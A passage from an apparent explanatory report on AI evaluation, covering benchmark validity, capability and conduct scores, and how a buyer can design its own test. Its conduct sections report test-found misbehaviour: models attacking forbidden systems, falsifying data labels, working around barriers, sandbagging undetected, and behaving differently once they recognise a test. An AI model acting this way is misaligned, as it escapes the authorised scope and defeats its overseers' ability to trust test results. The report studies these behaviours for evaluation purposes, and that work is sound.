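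The agents did all of the engineering except for one software bug that people had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the finished papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same approach.

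A larger budget would probably not have helped, since both agents spent less than half of their model budget. One run with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding tool produced similar failures. However, the study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and had their own answers to compare them with. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents might do better at research that requires less creativity. They also did not measure how the same agents score on a benchmark of research engineering, so their results can't be used to calculate how such scores relate to performance on the whole job. They did find that agents can have the ability such benchmarks test, and use it successfully for days, while lacking the judgement that the whole job requires.

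### What agreement between benchmarks supports

Someone could accept all of these objections and still defend benchmark scores, because models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. If scores were mostly the result of leaked answers and odd choices of task, a model's rank on one test would be a poor predictor of its rank on another. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind and still 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

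Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found even closer agreement among newer systems. The data cover 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. The mean rank correlation was 0.79, and a single underlying dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, including GDPval and a customer service test. Zhu expected these to share a dimension of their own, but they did not. Allowing for several dimensions improved predictions of their scores only slightly, and with some statistical methods made the predictions worse.

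This agreement has led some researchers to summarise a model with a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such numbers predict scores well, but also that one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a possible second dimension, barely distinguishable from noise, on which models score high if they are good at agent tasks but poor at vision and maths.

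Scores on different tests correlate partly because the data include models released years apart, which Epoch AI notes differ on almost any task. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation along the main dimension. A user choosing between two models released in the same month can therefore expect less agreement between tests than these correlations suggest.

It is also unclear whether the shared dimension is an ability at all. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together, found one factor behind 72% of the shared variation. A model's position on it was related to its size, meaning the number of parameters that training adjusts. Kearns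 suspected that the analysis had mistaken size for ability, and proposed a "structured capabilities model" with three parts:

1. A model's size influences several hidden capabilities.
2. Those capabilities determine its expected scores, along S-shaped curves.
3. Measurement error accounts for the difference between expected and actual scores.

This analysis replaced the dominant factor with two large ones, which explained 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a third that explained 14%. The third was strongest on questions that require several steps of reasoning. Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a single general ability, but the thesis's own comparisons make this doubtful. A version with the S-shaped curves but without size produced almost the same division, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curves seem to have split the factor. The new model also predicted scores on unseen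 groups of questions somewhat better than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

An analyst can find one general ability or three narrower ones in the same table of scores, depending on their assumptions. A buyer should be wary of a chart that gives a model separate scores for "reasoning" and "knowledge" unless someone has shown that those scores predict results on other work.

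None of this removes the agreement in rankings, which is useful evidence. A model that leads on many tests by a wide margin will probably also do better on a similar job that nobody has tested, and rising scores across many tests are good evidence that models are improving. But a correlation compares only relative positions. In this invented example, three users try the same four systems:

| System | Test score | Success for user 1 | Success for user 2 | Success for user 3 |
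|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 90% | 25% | 2% |
| Q | 60% | 93% | 30% | 5% |
| R | 70% | 96% | 35% | 12% |
| S | 80% | 99% | 40% | 30% |

A score of 50% on the test corresponds to a success rate of 90% for one user and 2% for another, even though the test ranks the systems perfectly for every user, with a correlation of 1.

Real correlations are below 1, which adds uncertainty. Suppose a user knows the average success rate across many systems on their own work, and those rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. If test scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.79 with those rates, predictions from the scores will still typically be off by 15 × √(1 − 0.79²), or about 9 points. The 95% margin is ±18 points, and it applies only after the user has collected results from their own work.

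Combining many benchmarks into an index doesn't show how often a system will succeed at a particular firm's work. Epoch AI calls a value on its Capabilities Index an abstract number and converts it back into expected scores on particular benchmarks. It can't convert the value into a success rate for a firm's invoices, because the index contains no results from them. If the firm already knows that a system scoring 50% on a benchmark files 30% of its invoices correctly, it can expect a system scoring 70% to file more of them correctly. To find out how many more, it would have to try the new system on some invoices.

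## Scores for conduct and for dangerous abilities

The firm with the invoices wants its system to succeed at whatever the test measures. But some tests measure abilities that people don't want a system to have, such as breaking into a computer network. These tests produce capability scores, which show what a system can do when it tries. Other tests check whether a system behaves well, for example by staying within its instructions or telling the truth when a lie would be convenient. These produce conduct scores, which show what a system tends to do.

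Suppose the system in the running example succeeded at 100 of 200 attempts to break into test networks. This shows that it can break into such networks, and 40 successes would support much the same conclusion. Now suppose it told the truth in 100 of 200 scenarios and lied in the rest. The testers may have chosen scenarios that made lying unusually likely, so we can't conclude that half of what it tells its users is false.

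### Dangerous abilities

An attacker usually needs only a low success rate. If a successful attack brings in £10,000 and a failed one costs £100 of computing time, the formula for unchecked output gives a required success rate of about 1%. The attacker can also try many times, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is a better guide to the danger than the average score.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests this kind of ability with a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt,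 and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

With so few attempts, the rates are very uncertain. The exact 95% intervals are about 7% to 65% for 3 of 10 and 26% to 88% for 6 of 10. Even if both versions had the same true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of comparisons.

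The first completion mattered more than either rate. A model can't get through 32 steps by guessing, so one completion is enough to show that it can carry out the whole attack, which no earlier result had shown. There is some danger even if the true rate is 7%, the bottom of the interval, because ten independent attempts would still include at least one completion about half of the time. At 30%, they would include one 97% of the time. Ten failures would have been much less conclusive, since a model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row.

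A low score for a dangerous ability is therefore only a lower bound, and more resources may raise it. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. In a separate set of shorter exercises, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest exercises on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

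A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated attack, on a network that controls industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. AISI therefore could not conclude that it was bad at attacking the industrial part. The newer version completed this attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A model might also do badly on purpose. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra could do so undetected when testers told it to.

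The lower bound applies only to networks like the simulated one. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. The simulation has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Completing it doesn't show that the model could take over a well-defended network, where staff might notice the first failed attempt and prevent a second.

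Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes some sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This is a fair objection to treating a test score as a forecast of disaster, but it is weaker evidence that the models lack the ability, because harm also depends on who can use them, what safeguards the companies add and how well the targets defend themselves.

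Companies can respond to a high capability score by adding safeguards instead of withholding the model. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger protection against misuse and with monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Whether these safeguards are enough depends partly on how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, which a capability score doesn't measure.

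### Conduct under temptation

How often a system misbehaves depends heavily on the situation. If a share wⱼ of a user's tasks puts the system in situation j, and it misbehaves in a share fⱼ of those tasks, then

rate in use = Σⱼ wⱼ × fⱼ

A test that tempts the system to lie estimates f only for tempting situations. Suppose the system lies in half of them and never lies otherwise. If one task in 1,000 is tempting, it lies in 0.05% of all tasks. If a debt-collection firm finds that one task in ten is tempting, the system lies in 5% of the firm's tasks. Even the lower rate would produce 500 lies in a million tasks, which may matter to a user who gives the system a lot of work.

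OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, show how much more often a model can misbehave when tempted than during ordinary work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI then built a test from some of the hardest problems in the same benchmark, planting a second copy of each answer on a nearby system that was easier to attack but off limits. At maximum reasoning effort and without the usual safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what seems to be the same test, without limiting the figure to maximum effort.

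OpenAI also gave Sol 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's records, in a simulated workspace. An AI monitor flagged 73 of the responses (0.135%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The two tests look for different behaviour, so one rate can't be converted into the other. But an estimate that Sol seriously misbehaves in half of its ordinary coding work would be several hundred times too high.

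The instructions a system is given also affect its score. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In tests with office software, telling Sol when to ask for approval reduced its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. The lower figure is more relevant to a firm that will give the system such an instruction.

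Two tests of whether models stay within bounds can rank the same models in opposite orders. Astra did far better than Sol in OpenAI's test, where it never attacked the forbidden system. In AISI's exercises, though, Astra completed an attack through open-source software in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The 29.2% and OpenAI's count of 60 in 499 probably come from different sets of runs. A conduct score can also depend on capability. Part of Astra's higher rate may reflect skill, because a weaker model could attempt an attack and fail to complete it.

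The table compares the two models on these tests and three others. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran the data-label test.

| Behaviour | Source | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked around a warning or barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted system | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels | Apollo Research, via OpenAI | 36% | 0.17% |
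| Caused an unintended outcome in office software | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Completed an out-of-scope attack | AISI, via Eastern Eye | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Serious flag on simulated staff tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Sol's rate of bad conduct ranges from about one in 700 to nearly two in three, depending on the test. Comparing two models on the same scenarios is safer than taking either model's rate literally. Astra did better than Sol on five of these six tests, but the exception still matters to anyone who plans to give Astra difficult security work.

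### A benchmark of honesty and other conduct

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, 217 of them about honesty. In one kind of scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a start-up accelerator. A model does well if it stands by its criticism and badly if it gives way without new evidence. Some scenarios continue, with more pressure, only if the model starts to give way. Claude Opus 4.5 marked each conversation from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a pass.

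Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 90.0% of the scenarios and Mistral Large 3 passed 42.8%. Llama 3.3 70B came closest to the running example, with 50.6%. The scenarios put models under pressure by design, and some imitate deliberate attacks, so this score doesn't mean that Llama behaves badly in half of its ordinary conversations. Human raters gave the scenarios 3.86 out of 5 for plausibility.

Newer models have done better on OpenAI's honesty tests. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its coding work more than four times as often as Astra, and failed to admit that its search tool was unavailable more than ten times as often. OpenAI picked the coding tasks to bring out dishonesty and doesn't expect the rates to match those in ordinary use.

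Models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on others. Petrova and Burden scored 24 models on 37 behaviours and found that one dimension accounted for 60.2% of the variation, while the next accounted for 7.8%. Scores on 36 behaviours rose along the main dimension, while self-preservation had a slightly negative relationship with it (−0.113). Petrova and Burden suggest this may reflect a tension between pursuing a goal and accepting shutdown, but with so few models, a relationship that weak could easily be chance.

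This general factor resembles the single dimension that other researchers found in capability scores. Among 19 models with a value on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the correlation between capability and the conduct factor was 0.72, so about half of the variation in conduct was shared with capability. But Petrova and Burden cite a result from MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy, in which honesty did not correlate with capability. Honesty in this narrow sense may therefore relate to capability differently than a broad mix of good conduct does.

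Petrova and Burden point out that the factor may reflect developers' training choices rather than a trait of the models, since companies that work hard on one kind of good behaviour may also work hard on others. The study also has more behaviours than models, and they call for a repeat with a larger sample. For a buyer, a high overall score is some evidence of good conduct in untested situations, but it can hide a particular weakness. In 14 of the 24 models, including the top three, the lowest category score was for resisting deliberate attacks.

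Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on several behaviours, which psychologists call a ceiling effect. The average was 4.65 out of 5 on requests for harmful content, and all 24 models got identical scores on 27 scenarios. These results could mean that current models handle these situations well or that the scenarios are too easy, so a high score on such a test is weak grounds for trust.

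Claude's scores as a judge are more dependable than the reasons it gives for them. When people scored 50 of the conversations, their average scores correlated at 0.84 with Claude's, but they and Claude rarely identified the same faults. A user who wants to know exactly what a model did wrong needs to read the conversations.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

Suppose a user is 90% sure that a system is trustworthy, meaning that it would stay within its instructions in real use. A trustworthy system passes a conduct test 95% of the time, and an untrustworthy one passes it 80% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

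new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if trustworthy / chance of the result if untrustworthy)

Before the test, the odds that the system is trustworthy are 9 to 1, or 90%. After a pass they become 9 × 0.95/0.80, or 10.7 to 1, a probability of 91%. After a failure they become 9 × 0.05/0.20, or 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. A pass barely raises the probability because most untrustworthy systems also pass, while a failure lowers it much more because an untrustworthy system is four times as likely to fail as a trustworthy one.

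This asymmetry comes from the two pass rates. On a much harder test that trustworthy systems pass half the time and untrustworthy ones 5% of the time, a pass would raise a 90% probability that a system is trustworthy to 99%, and a failure would lower it only to 83%. A score of 50% could then be a good sign. The strength of the evidence depends on how differently the two kinds of system would do, which testers can rarely measure because they would need a collection of systems they already knew to be untrustworthy.

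How much repeating the test helps depends on whether the results are independent. If they are, ten passes on the easier test raise the user's confidence that the system is trustworthy from 90% to 98%. But the 80% could also mean that four out of five untrustworthy systems pass every time and the fifth never does. In that case, ten passes would raise the user's confidence little more than one would, because an untrustworthy system that passes once will keep passing.

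### When a system recognises the test

An untrustworthy system that recognises a test may behave well during it, which would bring its pass rate closer to that of a trustworthy system. The table shows the effect on a 90% prior if the untrustworthy system passes 95% of the tests it recognises and 80% of the others.

| Tests the untrustworthy system recognises | Its pass rate | Probability of trustworthiness after a pass | After a failure |
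|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 91.4% | 69.2% |
| Half | 87.5% | 90.7% | 78.3% |
| All | 95% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

In the last row, neither result changes anything. The system's score has gone up, but the test no longer contains any information about trustworthiness.

Researchers look for this awareness in a model's written reasoning. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it had risen from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental OpenAI training run. According to OpenAI, when Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra a year later, the model expressed awareness of the evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend.

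In Apollo's test of data labels, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol did so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model so often detected that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always explain a model's good behaviour. In the simulated staff tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this awareness in 9.6% of responses, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra also had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol, and the reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed signs of awareness. This is reasonable evidence that test awareness isn't the only reason Astra did better on these tasks, although a model may recognise a test without saying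 so in its reasoning. OpenAI likens tests on which models reason about how they will be graded to contaminated tests.

A system may also behave worse because it thinks a situation isn't real. In AISI's exercises, Astra often considered that its targets might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it was right that a target was simulated, the attacks would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in real networks. If such cases raised the trustworthy system's failure rate from 5% to 15%, a failure would lower the user's 90% confidence in the system only to 87%. But a system that attacks whatever it believes to be simulated is dangerous if it is sometimes mistaken, and AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting out of bounds.

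### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Conduct tests have stopped the release of a major model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what work it had done.

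The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report that did not name the evaluations. Comparing a model with its predecessor avoids some of the problems with conduct scores, because a test too provocative to give a realistic rate of misbehaviour can still show that one model misbehaves more often than another. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also become less "lazy" on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The same persistence might well have raised the model's score on a capability test.

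None of these accounts gives a score, a number of scenarios or a margin of error, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether it differed from its predecessor by more than chance would produce. The decision is still informative because OpenAI had a commercial reason to launch on time. It also fits the Bayesian calculation, in which one failure can outweigh several passes.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The same month, it released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Both have a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's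 first public model with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. These ratings describe what GPT-6.2 Astra can do. A buyer would need conduct results to know whether it stays within its authorised scope more reliably than GPT-6.1 Astra did.

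## Designing an evaluation that can settle the question

Buyers can commission a test when published scores don't give them the evidence they need. Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, the order record and the shop's policy, then issues a full or partial refund, refuses the request, or passes it to a clerk. It is the system from the running example, so it will get 100 of 200 requests right, but the shop doesn't know that yet.

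Official guidance covers much of the routine work. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited the draft in its own guidance. That guidance assumes testers use existing benchmarks and doesn't cover how to build a new test or how to interpret the results, which the shop needs most.

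Another draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), comes closer. It sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. Corporate Compliance Insights says the aim should be to learn what the organisation needs to know about the system in its intended use, rather than to show that it "passed".

### The claim and the decision rule

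The shop starts by writing down the claim it wants to make: "On refund requests like those of the past three months, the agent pays the right amount to the right customer at least 95% of the time, with nobody checking." Many buyers start instead with a question such as "Is it good at customer service?", which no test can settle.

The 95% comes from the shop's costs. A correct decision saves £4 of a clerk's time and a wrong one costs a net £76, so the required success rate is 76/80. The required rate is much lower if a clerk checks the agent's work. A clerk takes 12 minutes to handle a request and four minutes to check a draft, so if the clerk catches every error, the agent needs to be right only a third of the time. An agent with 90% accuracy may therefore be adequate when a clerk checks its work but not when it acts alone. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*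 (2026), from the group behind the reliability metrics described earlier, recommends that every claim about a result state which of these arrangements it covers.

The shop should also fix its decision rule before anyone sees a result. Suppose the agent must get 59 requests right without a failure. An agent that is right exactly 95% of the time has a 5% chance of passing. If the supplier may try five times, each time with new requests, that chance rises to 22%. If the shop instead allows one failure in the 59, provided the agent then gets 34 more requests right, the chance is 7.5%.

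The International Network recommends preregistration, in which testers write and approve the plan, and even a draft of the report, before they start working with the model. The shop can do this by writing its final report with blanks for the numbers. It should also write down what it will do in response to each possible result. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that results should directly determine whether an organisation approves a system, widens its use, withdraws it or gives it more autonomy.

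### Hard tasks or representative tasks

A test that ranks models needs hard tasks. El Filali and Bedar report that Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, considers a new benchmark already dead if the best model scores 80% on it. They suggest that leading models should score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark is introduced. Builders can also select tasks on which systems differ. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes a small pilot that kept the tasks that best separated 15 systems, and the variance between the systems' scores rose more than a hundredfold.

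A test that estimates success in use needs representative tasks, including the routine ones. Suppose 120 of a shop's 200 requests are routine and every agent gets them right, while the shop's agent gets 40 of the other 80. It would succeed on 80% of the shop's work but score 50% on a test made only from the hard requests. The hard test would be better for choosing between two agents, but both would score lower on it than they would in use. A shop that needs to know whether to use an agent at all should draw requests at random from its own records.

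Staff who pick tasks by hand tend to choose the requests they remember, which are usually the strange ones. A random sample avoids this but includes few rare requests. If 2% of requests are for more than £500, a sample of 200 will contain about four. The shop can test 50 extra requests over £500, report the results separately, and weight them at 2% in any overall figure.

The tasks should also include the conditions of the work, such as the real order database and its missing entries. The US government plans similar testing for the AI it buys. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, NIST will help the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs a shared AI platform for the government, do hands-on testing "within real federal workflows".

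### A reference solver

Before testing the agent, the shop should check that someone can pass the test. A senior clerk who hasn't seen the answer key works through the requests with the same records and tools the agent will have. The clerk shouldn't draw on other knowledge, such as memories of the customer, because the agent won't have it. Where the clerk and the key disagree, a third person decides which is right.

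*SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) shows what this check can prevent. Huang studies ways to repair the written instructions that tell AI agents how to use software tools. The benchmark has 344 tasks and 20 tools with deliberately bad instructions, plus a good set of instructions written by hand for each tool. An agent with the good instructions should succeed in close to the fewest possible tool calls.

An earlier dataset failed this check when Huang ran it. With perfect instructions, the agent completed only 51 of 60 tasks and cost 3.4 times the ideal. One of the repair methods had closed 58% of the gap between the bad instructions and the ideal, more than the 37% closed by the supposedly perfect instructions. A method can't beat a true ceiling, so Huang ran no further comparison on that dataset. The check needed only two test runs, one with the bad instructions and one with the perfect ones.

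Some real requests are ambiguous, and the right response is to ask the customer a question. If the clerk's answer differs from the key on such a request, the shop should keep the task and correct the key so that asking counts as a pass. If the shop removed these requests, the score would apply only to customers who write clearly.

### The number of tasks

To show a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, the shop needs a test that an agent below 95% would pass at most 5% of the time. With no failures allowed, this takes n tasks, where

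0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such n is 59. The shop needs 93 tasks if it allows one failure and 124 if it allows two. The table shows how often agents of different quality would pass.

| Failures allowed | Tasks | Passes if right 95% of the time | 97% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5% | 17% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 5% | 23% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 5% | 28% | 87% |

All three tests protect the shop equally well against a bad agent, but the 59-task test also rejects most good ones. An agent that is right 97% of the time meets the requirement but fails this test five times in six. A shop that chooses the smallest test because it is cheap may therefore turn away an agent worth having, and a failure gives the shop little evidence about whether the agent was bad or unlucky.

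The closer the agent's true rate is to the bar, the more tasks the shop needs to tell which side it is on. For an 80% chance of showing that an agent is above 95%, the shop needs about 120 tasks if the true rate is 99%, 630 if it is 97% and 2,700 if it is 96%. Many researchers use tests too small for the differences they want to measure. Huang calculates that a test with 20 tools would detect a difference of 0.2 in cost ratio between two methods only 54% of the time, and that detecting it 80% of the time would take 39 tools.

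By the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no failures in n tasks can be 95% confident that the system's failure rate is below about 3/n. If the failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n tasks is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᶠ when f is small. That chance is 5% when nf is about 3. Showing that the failure rate is below 5% therefore takes about 60 tasks without a failure, and a limit of 1% takes about 300.

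This matches the 300 tasks per length that Thomas Kwa of METR gave for a 99% time horizon. The variety he asks for matters because 300 versions of the same request, with different names and amounts, could all miss the kind of request the agent gets wrong.

His other condition, that far fewer than 1% of the tasks have faults, follows from the same arithmetic. If each of 300 tasks has a 1% chance of a wrong answer key, an agent that made no mistakes would be marked wrong on at least one of them 95% of the time. At 0.1%, this would still happen about a quarter of the time. A shop that wants to prove 99% reliability therefore has to spend heavily on checking its tasks as well as collecting them.

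### Repeats or more tasks

The Princeton University researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, because a single run can't show how consistent an agent is. But for estimating the average success rate, adding a new task improves the estimate more than repeating an old one, if both take the same resources.

They seldom cost the same. Suppose it costs a to prepare and check a task and r to run and grade one attempt. With B and W again standing for the variance between tasks and between attempts, the number of attempts per task that gives the most precise average for the money is

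k = √(W/B × a/r)

Suppose that a = £40, r = £2, and the success rates on different tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that W/B = 2. The formula gives k = √40, or about six. With £4,000, the shop could test 95 requests once each, with a margin of ±10.1 points, or 80 requests five times each, with a margin of ±7.5 points.

Repeating a task doesn't count toward the 59 tasks in the test. An agent that always fails on one type of request in ten has a 0.2% chance of getting through 59 different requests without a failure. If the shop ran 12 requests five times each, it would have 60 results, but the agent would have a 28% chance of getting through without a failure.

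Repeating a test can also mislead if the repeats don't produce new answers. Anand found that a service relaying questions to AI judges returned a stored copy of the first answer in 99.8% of repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Separate runs of the same system can also differ a lot. When Huang compared pairs of evaluations of identical instructions, about one in eight pairs differed enough to count as a win for one side. The shop should measure this variation by testing an unchanged agent twice before it concludes that a new version is better.

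### Human, program or AI grader

A program can grade most refunds by comparing the payment record with the answer key. The tone of the message to the customer has no answer key, so the shop might ask an AI model to judge it. Anand studied how reliably such judges can tell systems apart, using 350,000 judgements of 14 models under three prompts each. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between systems. With a single judge, it approaches a limit as the number of items grows:

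reliability → S / (S + J)

S is the variance between systems, and J is the variance from judges' preferences for particular systems. A judge that gives higher scores to long answers will favour a wordy system however many items there are, so adding items doesn't reduce J.

Suppose that S = 4, J = 1, and the other errors contribute 30 divided by the number of items. Reliability is then 4/6 = 0.67 with 30 items and 4/5.1 = 0.78 with 300. It can't exceed 0.80, no matter how many items are added. A second judge with different preferences would halve J and raise that limit to 0.89.

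With current models as judges, the limit is often high enough to be harmless. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, it was 0.60 when Anand included all nine judges, one of which was chosen because it was weak. With six current models as judges, it was 0.798, just below the conventional standard of 0.8, and on three other sets of questions it was between 0.83 and 0.93.

Changing the question improved reliability more than adding judges. When Anand scored answers on MT-Bench's original scale, with reference answers for some questions, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to three. Asking which of two answers was better raised the limit on reliability to 0.986, although that figure comes from only 11 systems. In this format, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Testers can cancel most of that bias by showing each pair in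 both orders.

Anand's reliability concerns comparisons between systems, but a shop may need a success rate. A lenient judge raises every system's score, so the ranking stays the same but each success rate is too high. Judge errors can also lower the rate. If a judge passes 95% of correct work and 10% of incorrect work, an agent that is right 98% of the time scores 93%. Asking the judge which of two answers is better doesn't give a success rate, because the better of two refund decisions can still be wrong.

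The International Network therefore asks testers to compare AI judges with people on a representative sample, and suggests a technique called prediction-powered inference. In the simplest version, the AI judge marks everything, people mark a random sample, and testers adjust the judge's overall average by the average difference between the two sets of marks on that sample. For example, if the judge passes 54% of 1,000 messages, and its pass rate on the 200 that people also marked is five percentage points higher than theirs, the corrected estimate is 49%. The correction treats the human marks as accurate, so mistakes in them can make the estimate wrong.

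### Confidence, severity and the summary number

For every request, the shop should record how confident the agent was and, if it failed, how much harm the failure would have done. The Princeton University researchers advise reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average. They also warn that faults in an answer key distort measures of confidence more than they distort accuracy. If the key marks a correct solution as wrong, an agent that was rightly confident looks overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from tau-bench, the predictability scores of almost all the agents improved.

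This profile contains more information than a single score, but it can make a decision harder. If the shop sets five requirements, and a good agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, the agent will meet all five only 59% of the time. If the shop sets none, someone can always find a number in the profile that supports the answer they wanted. A workable compromise is to base the decision on one number, name one or two failures that disqualify the agent regardless of that number, and use the rest of the profile to decide what to fix.

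### Sealed tasks

The people who tune the agent shouldn't see the requests used for its final test. The International Network recommends three separate sets: two to five tasks to explore with, a tuning set of 70–80% of the tasks, and an evaluation set of 20–30% for the final result. If the shop collected 260 requests, this would leave between 52 and 78 for the final test, which may be too few even for the 59-task rule. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. The shop could reasonably tune on 60 requests and hold back the other 200 for the final test.

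Governments are building sealed tests too. In July 2026, NIST started a programme to run models on data their developers can't see. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) says that the programme began with three tests and results from one model, and that published scores will include measures of uncertainty. Organisations can offer their own data and receive results for leading models on it. The first tests concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which also warns that scores on them may not carry over to new data and tasks. Sealing a test prevents models from memorising the answers, but it doesn't make the tasks more similar to the work of a refund desk.

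A private test doesn't automatically stay secret, because testing a hosted model means sending every request to the company that hosts it. The shop can keep the answer key on its own computers, forbid the company by contract from training on its data, and draw new requests for each round. Requests that arrived last week are the safest, because no model finished before then can have seen them.

### Reliance in stages

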